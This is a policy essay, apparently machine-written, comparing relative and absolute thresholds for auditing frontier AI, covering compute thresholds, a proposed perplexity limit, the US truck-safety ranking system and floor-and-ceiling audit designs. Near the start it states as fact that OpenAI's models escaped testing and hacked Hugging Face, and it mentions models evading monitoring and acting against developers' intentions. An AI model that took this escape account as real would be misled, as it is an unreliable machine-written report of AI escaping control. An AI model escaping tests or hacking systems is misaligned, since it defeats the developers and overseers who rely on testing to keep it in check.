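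Anthropic called 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. IT之家 also reports his view that the rules did not cover an incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because they relied on the 10^26 threshold.

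In that incident, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked the site. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI then asked the state to toughen a law it had once opposed. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asks Congress for mandatory national rules based on capability, whereas the state laws use compute totals.

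EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, the investor who objected to Anthropic's draft bill in October, argued on 30 November that a threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers and so give richer ones an advantage. Companies do sometimes support regulation that hurts their rivals more than themselves, but according to IT之家, the lower threshold would apply only to large developers. Sacks also puts leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, which does not fit most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

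A company can accept a low threshold for auditing models and still argue for a high threshold for blocking them, which matters more. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, a confidential Anthropic proposal would reserve blocking for models that threaten more than $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. More models would then be audited, but the government could block only the most dangerous.

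### A limit on perplexity

Developers can also try to influence which score a limit uses. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their systems may become relative to people. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. These limits would restrict capability directly instead of triggering an audit, but they are still absolute rules that developers could game in the same ways.

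Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a shared measure. It shows how well a model predicts text, and it comes from a quantity called the pre-training loss, L:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^L

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the word, or part of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one-half, its perplexity falls to 2. The limit would therefore be a minimum, and developers would agree not to train models with a perplexity below it until they had the safeguards.

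Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) summarises these drawbacks and includes scores from Anthropic's overall measure of capability.

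First, loss does not reflect what a model learns after pre-training. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily game the measure by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model was no weaker. His third is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. Kaplan thinks this stage is more likely to teach models to act against their developers' intentions, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

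Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but others support much of the criticism. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree that developers could game perplexity, and think the limit would depend on either the companies' good faith or technically skilled auditors. Even those auditors might struggle, because a developer could have legitimate reasons for a training change that also raised perplexity. Neither Kaplan nor Larsen and colleagues describe a company that has gamed perplexity in this way.

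The objection that perplexity misses later training has better evidence. Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who first proposed the measure, concedes the point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A perplexity limit slightly beyond GPT-4's level might therefore have missed nearly three years of progress. The graph may be imprecise because OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

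Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as that of the best such models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same were true of the leading companies' private models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov considers that far from certain, especially because companies under a limit would put more effort into the methods it left open.

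Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal if a reasonable third party oversees it. They expect blatant gaming to be noticeable and think the companies could improve the standard over time. Kaplan wants to track other measures alongside loss, including a model's capability after all its training and its ability to evade monitoring. Developers would find it harder to make a model look weak on every measure, but somebody would have to decide how to combine the measures.

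### Racing ahead or holding back

If the score measures capability, a relative rule taxes leadership and an absolute rule taxes crossing the line. The two taxes affect different decisions.

Under an "audit the top two" rule, a developer can improve as fast as it likes without being audited, as long as two rivals stay ahead. If the third-place developer overtakes a leader, it has to pay for an audit, and the developer it pushes out of the top two no longer does. A developer already in the lead pays no more for audits if it extends its lead.

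With an audit threshold of 70, a developer whose system scores 68 pays for an audit if it raises the score to 72, but pays nothing more for raising it to 90. The developer therefore has a reason either to stop just below the threshold or to go well past it.

A relative rule could also encourage developers to delay a release until a rival has taken the top place. An audit alone would rarely justify a long delay. If the audit cost $5 million and a new model would earn $500 million of profit a year, waiting would cost about $1.4 million a day, so a four-day delay would cost more than the audit. But if the selected developer also had to wait two months for government approval, selection would cost it about $88 million in audit costs and lost profit, giving it a much stronger reason to wait for a rival. These figures are illustrative, and no study has measured the effect among AI developers.

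Competition, however, gives developers a reason to stay ahead even if leading means being audited. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. If this is right, the burden of an ordinary audit on leading developers is probably too small to slow the race much.

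Stopping at a limit does not necessarily stop progress either. Companies could spend the time finding better ways to train models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* when summarizing Anthropic's reply. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused improvements an "overhang". If the companies later relaxed the limit, or one of them broke it, capability could jump. Rivals could also steal the improvements in the meantime.

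A relative rule based on risk would give developers better incentives than one based on capability. A developer could then lead the field in capability and still avoid an audit by being more careful than its rivals. Regulators would first need a measure of carefulness that developers could not easily fake.

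## Can a relative and an absolute rule be combined?

A regulator can combine relative and absolute rules in three ways. It can rank only the systems above a fixed threshold, much as American truck-safety regulators apply a fixed test to companies before ranking them. It can adjust the threshold as conditions change, which AI laws in Europe and California provide for. Or it can audit every system above a high threshold and rank the ones below it. This third approach is hypothetical, but it works better than a purely relative or purely absolute rule when the regulator doesn't know whether most systems will turn out to be safe or risky.

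### Ranking truck companies

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) oversees about 550,000 American truck and bus companies, known as carriers, and chooses which ones to investigate mainly by percentile rank. At Congress's request, a panel of experts reviewed the method in the National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017).

Police and other inspectors carry out about 3.5 million roadside inspections a year and check for some 900 violations. FMCSA sorts the violations into categories such as unsafe driving and vehicle maintenance, and adds a category for crashes. In most categories, a carrier's score is its number of violations divided by its number of inspections, with more weight on recent and serious violations. FMCSA then ranks the carrier against others of similar size and type. Carriers above a set percentile may receive a warning letter or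 an investigation. According to the National Academies panel, each year FMCSA sends about 20,000 letters, conducts about 15,000 investigations, and suspends or revokes about 800 carriers' right to operate.

FMCSA applies a fixed test of whether a carrier has enough data before ranking it, and only about 200,000 carriers pass. Without the test, a company with one truck and two inspections could rank almost anywhere by chance. But 44 per cent of carriers are owner-operators, so a stricter test would leave out a large part of the industry.

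Carriers complained to the panel that they could improve and still rank worse. Suppose a carrier cuts its violations from 3.0 to 2.4 per ten inspections while its typical competitor goes from 2.5 to 1.5. The carrier has become safer, but it has gone from 20 per cent more violations than the competitor to 60 per cent more, so its percentile will probably get worse.

The panel saw advantages in both kinds of measure. The industry is steadily getting safer, so a fixed standard would eventually become irrelevant, while a ranking lets FMCSA keep pressing for improvement. A ranking also suits an agency with a fixed budget. The panel recommended choosing carriers by both their percentile and their underlying score, and calculating percentiles across all carriers as well as within groups. It asked for "some objective formula" but did not specify one.

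The formula would strongly affect which carriers are selected. Suppose the two lines are the 80th percentile and a score of 2.0. If FMCSA required a carrier to exceed both, it would not select a carrier at the 85th percentile with a score of 1.8. This would spare carriers in a safe industry from investigation and save staff time. If exceeding either line were enough, FMCSA would select that carrier and also one at the 60th percentile with a score of 2.3. This would protect the public when most carriers are dangerous, but it could require more investigations than the staff could handle.

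### What the truck regulator changed

FMCSA proposed a new method in February 2023 and confirmed most of it in its *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024). FMCSA kept the percentiles, and its list of seven changes does not include the panel's two-part measure. FMCSA also rejected a statistical model that the panel had recommended, partly because the model was too complex. An association of independent drivers worried that FMCSA had not properly considered the panel's other recommendations.

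One of the changes adds an absolute element. In five categories, including vehicle maintenance and hours of service, FMCSA will calculate a percentile only for carriers with a violation in the past 12 months. A carrier without one will therefore not qualify for an intervention in those categories, however much its competitors improve.

Two safety groups objected that the change does not account for uninspected carriers. FMCSA replied that every new carrier receives a safety audit, and that a separate system directs inspectors towards carriers with little recent history. An AI regulator would need a similar safeguard, because a developer may have no known problems only because nobody has examined it.

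FMCSA also sets a higher percentile threshold for categories with a weaker link to crashes. For driver fitness and hazardous materials, a carrier has to do worse than 90 per cent of its peers to cross it. This makes a relative rule partly reflect actual danger without requiring a fixed standard for each carrier.

In FMCSA's own analysis, the new method would select 3 per cent more carriers than the old one. The carriers it selected had 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 5.00 nationally, and their crash rate was 10 per cent higher than that of the carriers the old method selected. The improvement is modest, and FMCSA tested the changes together, so its analysis does not show how much the 12-month condition contributed. *The Government is Changing How it Prioritizes Motor Carriers for Enforcement* (Lockridge, 2024) reported that the agency had not yet announced when the changes would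 take effect.

The trucking system would be hard to copy for AI because there are so few AI developers. Coach operators asked FMCSA to rank them only against each other, but the agency refused because 1,963 companies, out of 764,117, were too few for stable comparisons. If 20 AI developers passed a compute threshold, each would account for five percentile points, and one newcomer could move several others across a percentile cutoff. When there are so few, a regulator should probably rank developers by their scores and audit a fixed number, without using percentiles.

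### Lines that move automatically

*Training Compute Thresholds* distinguishes thresholds that officials update from those that move by a preset rule, such as the frontier-connected threshold. A rule could also move the threshold according to how many cases pass it. For example, a school authority might raise the score needed for a top grade by 5 points whenever three-quarters of schools reached it. Schools would know the standard for the coming year, and the top grade would still distinguish between them.

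The same rule would be dangerous for audits, because raising an audit threshold releases systems from scrutiny, whereas raising the line for a top grade makes the standard stricter. Suppose a regulator audits every system that scores 70 or more, and raises the threshold by 5 points in any year when more than half of the field reaches it. A new weakness then adds 40 points to the scores of systems A to J, up to the maximum of 100. Eight systems reach the threshold in the first year. After four increases the threshold is 90, and the regulator has stopped auditing F, G and H, although they are as dangerous as before.

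A safer rule would move the threshold according to what auditors find near it. If an audit costs 1 and finding a serious flaw saves 10, audits just above the threshold are worthwhile when at least one in ten finds such a flaw. The regulator could lower the threshold when the rate was higher than that, and raise it when the rate was lower. The number of systems above the threshold would not affect where it was set. Ten audits would be too few to justify a change, because if the true rate were exactly one in ten, there would be a 35 per cent chance of finding no serious flaws in ten audits. The regulator would therefore have to combine several years of results.

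### Lines that officials can move

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The Commission can do this through delegated acts, a form of secondary law, without asking legislators to rewrite the Act. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

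These reasons do not all favor moving the threshold in the same direction. Heim and Koessler read the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as referring to the frontier at any given time, so they think the threshold should follow the frontier, which has meant larger training runs. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler also think the reference to hardware may reflect a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips let more companies train a model with 10^25 operations but don't make that model more dangerous. The article also leaves out two reasons they consider crucial: better knowledge of which models are risky and changes in society's ability to cope with them.

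As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used this power, since the threshold is still 10^25 operations even though frontier models are trained with well over that amount.

California's officials have less power. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power and asked the Department of Technology for annual recommendations instead, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The first annual review is due in 2027, so the state has not yet used the process.

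*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) urged policymakers to make sure they could replace a threshold's metric as well as change its value. Governor Gavin Newsom had requested the report from experts in 2024. Commenters on the draft agreed that thresholds must adapt over time, but disagreed about how useful compute thresholds are.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with the purpose of the rule. A law meant to spare start-ups could use company size, one meant to prevent misuse could use tests of dangerous capabilities, and one meant to prevent widespread disruption could use the number of people affected. Policymakers should then consider how early a developer can know its score, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Training compute does fairly well on these counts but predicts risk poorly,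 so Bommasani and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, if at all.

The report also warns against relying on ordinary measures of company size. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small developer can build an influential model, while a large firm in another industry might only be experimenting with AI. California's revenue threshold does not capture large firms that are only experimenting, because it applies only to companies that also pass the compute threshold, but it can still miss a small developer with an influential model.

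A year after SB 53 passed, the question of coverage was still open. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the early decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years. They also warn that acting before there is enough evidence can entrench ineffective rules, while waiting for more can leave society exposed.

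The dilemma applies to moving a threshold as well as to setting one. If officials raise the threshold too late, some developers pay for unnecessary audits, but if they raise it too early, a dangerous model may go unexamined. This is an argument for letting officials lower the threshold quickly but requiring more evidence before they raise it.

### Should the line rise as society adapts?

Heim and Koessler argue that a model with a given capability may become less dangerous as society learns to manage it. Regulators could then raise the compute threshold and still cover the models that pose a given level of risk. The model may also become more dangerous if attackers become more numerous or more willing to use AI, and regulators might then have to lower the threshold.

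Suppose again that an audit costs 1 and a serious flaw does 10 of damage, so the break-even probability of a flaw is 0.10. If better defences halve the damage, the break-even probability rises to 0.20, and the regulator can raise its audit threshold to that level without accepting more avoidable harm.

Now suppose defences haven't improved, but the regulator raises the line to 0.20 because too many systems exceed 0.10. Each unaudited system with a probability of 0.15 leaves an expected loss of 1.5, which an audit costing 1 would have prevented. Heim and Koessler think a regulator might reasonably raise a threshold to reduce the burden on smaller developers and its own staff, but say that it would be accepting more risk to society.

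Officials could use an adaptation clause to disguise a decision to raise the line because they have too few auditors. Adaptation is hard to measure, and a regulator short of auditors has an incentive to conclude that it has happened. The standard would then rise with the field, as a relative one does, while still looking absolute. One safeguard would be to ask whether the regulator would have raised the line if the number of systems above it had stayed the same. Officials could also be required to publish evidence of adaptation from outside the AI industry, such as how quickly hospitals and banks repair newly discovered software flaws.

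Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms can be an argument for either raising or lowering a compute threshold. Suppose developers each year need only a third as much compute as the year before to reach a given capability. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two to keep covering that capability. But many more developers, including start-ups and academics, could afford to train at that level, so the lower threshold could cover them too.

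Combining the rules eases this conflict. A regulator could lower the compute threshold so that dangerous models stay above it, require only basic reporting from everyone above it, and use a ranking to decide who gets a full audit. That would also answer part of David Sacks's complaint, relayed by 24/7 Wall St., that a threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover start-ups. They would still have to report, but most would not face an audit.

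### A floor and a ceiling

A regulator could also set two fixed lines and rank only the systems between them. It never audits a system below the floor because of its rank, and always audits a system above the ceiling. Any remaining staff work down the ranking between the two lines. If H systems are above the ceiling, M are between the lines, and the regulator has staff for K audits, the number of audits is

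H + the smaller of M and (K − H)

When H is greater than K, the regulator carries out H audits and has to find extra staff.

The table applies the combined rule to systems A to J, with a floor of 50, a ceiling of 85 and enough staff for three audits. Scores can range from 0 to 100.

| Field | Top three | 70 or more | Floor and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Every score 40 points lower | 3 | 0 | 1 |
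| Every score 40 points higher | 3 | 8 | 6 |

The combined rule saves two audits when the field is safe and adds three when it is risky. It adds fewer than the absolute rule because systems G and H, at 80 and 73, fall between the two thresholds. Whether skipping them is acceptable depends on how the regulator chose the ceiling. The regulator should set it at the level where leaving a system unaudited would be indefensible, even when auditors are scarce.

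Having two lines also gives developers less reason to make small changes to a score. In the original field, A's developer would gain nothing by cutting its score from 91 to 84, because A would still rank among the top three. Under a single threshold of 70, D's developer could avoid an audit by cutting its score from 72 to 69. The floor can still create this incentive in a safe field. When every score is 40 points lower, A scores 51 and could avoid its audit by losing 2 points.

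The ceiling works only if the regulator can fund an audit of every system above it. If the regulator has staff for three audits and can't hire more, then when six systems exceed the ceiling, the rule becomes "audit the top three" again. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several ways to pay for audits, including funds run by regulators, payments from insurers and a levy on the industry. It says even a small levy could greatly expand the supply of audits, but does not recommend a particular method because the evidence is limited. A levy on every developer above the floor could build up a reserve in years when few systems exceed the ceiling. If developers pay for their own audits, as in Illinois, funding rises automatically when more of them qualify, but auditors have a reason to please their clients.

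Funding would not quickly produce experienced auditors, so the regulator might also vary the depth of the audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance. It recommends the lowest as a starting point for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Specialists could probably provide the lower two levels widely, but the top two are not yet feasible.

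A regulator could give every system above the ceiling at least a basic audit and use the ranking to decide which ones get a deeper one. But basic audits could become a formality. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a threshold that creates a lot of demand may encourage auditors to "churn out" poor work. Basic audits would be more useful if a worrying result automatically led to a deeper audit.

### Reserving some audits for chance

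None of these designs would catch a dangerous system that scores below the floor. The regulator could also pick some systems to audit at random, as tax authorities do with their research audits.

Suppose a regulator oversees 100 systems and has staff for ten audits a year. It selects eight systems by rule and two at random from the other 92. If a fifth of those 92 had a serious flaw, the two random audits would have a 36 per cent chance of finding at least one flawed system. Over five years, ten random audits would have an 89 per cent chance.

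Those audits would reveal a badly wrong score but would give only a rough estimate of how many systems are flawed. If two of the ten found a serious flaw, the best estimate would be about 18 flawed systems among the 92, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 51. The regulator could also miss flaws in the two systems a year that the random audits displaced. If those systems each had a 20 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and the randomly chosen ones had a 2 per cent chance, the regulator would find 0.36 fewer flaws a year on average.

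This seems a reasonable trade-off while risk scores are so new. The results would help officials decide whether to move the floor without relying on how developers compare with one another. The chance of being audited would also give developers below the floor some reason to be careful. FMCSA steers inspectors towards carriers with little inspection history, and the regulator could similarly make a developer more likely to be picked the longer it had gone without an audit. It would then have to weight the results to get a fair estimate for the whole field.

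### The cost in predictability

Every added part makes a rule harder to explain. FMCSA decided to simplify its method even though it used only percentiles. It merged 959 violations into 116 groups and replaced a severity scale of 1 to 10 with one of 1 to 2. The main truckers' association supported the decision to reject the panel's statistical model because drivers and companies need to understand how the system works. But several groups feared the simpler scale would no longer separate serious violations from minor ones.

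Timing is the larger problem for AI developers. A developer can estimate how much compute training will use before it starts, but it cannot know a model's capability test results until after training, and the model's rank also depends on what rivals release. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses a relative definition of frontier AI, but accepts that thresholds for compute, revenue or spending are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies. It also warns that small start-ups unable to afford even a basic audit might not launch a product. If they could not tell whether they would need an audit, some might give up earlier.

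The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by ranking systems on a fixed date each year and announcing the floor, the ceiling and the number of audits in advance. A developer well above the ceiling or well below the floor would then know whether to expect an audit, apart from the small chance of a random one. Only those in between would have to guess, which in the original field means four of the ten developers, B to E.

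Moving the floor and ceiling closer together would leave fewer developers unsure whether they will be audited, but the regulator would also use the ranking to decide fewer cases. The rule is purely absolute if both lines are at 70, and purely relative if the floor is 0 and no system can reach the ceiling. The regulator can start with a wide gap while it has few auditors and little confidence in its scores, then narrow the gap as it gains more of each.
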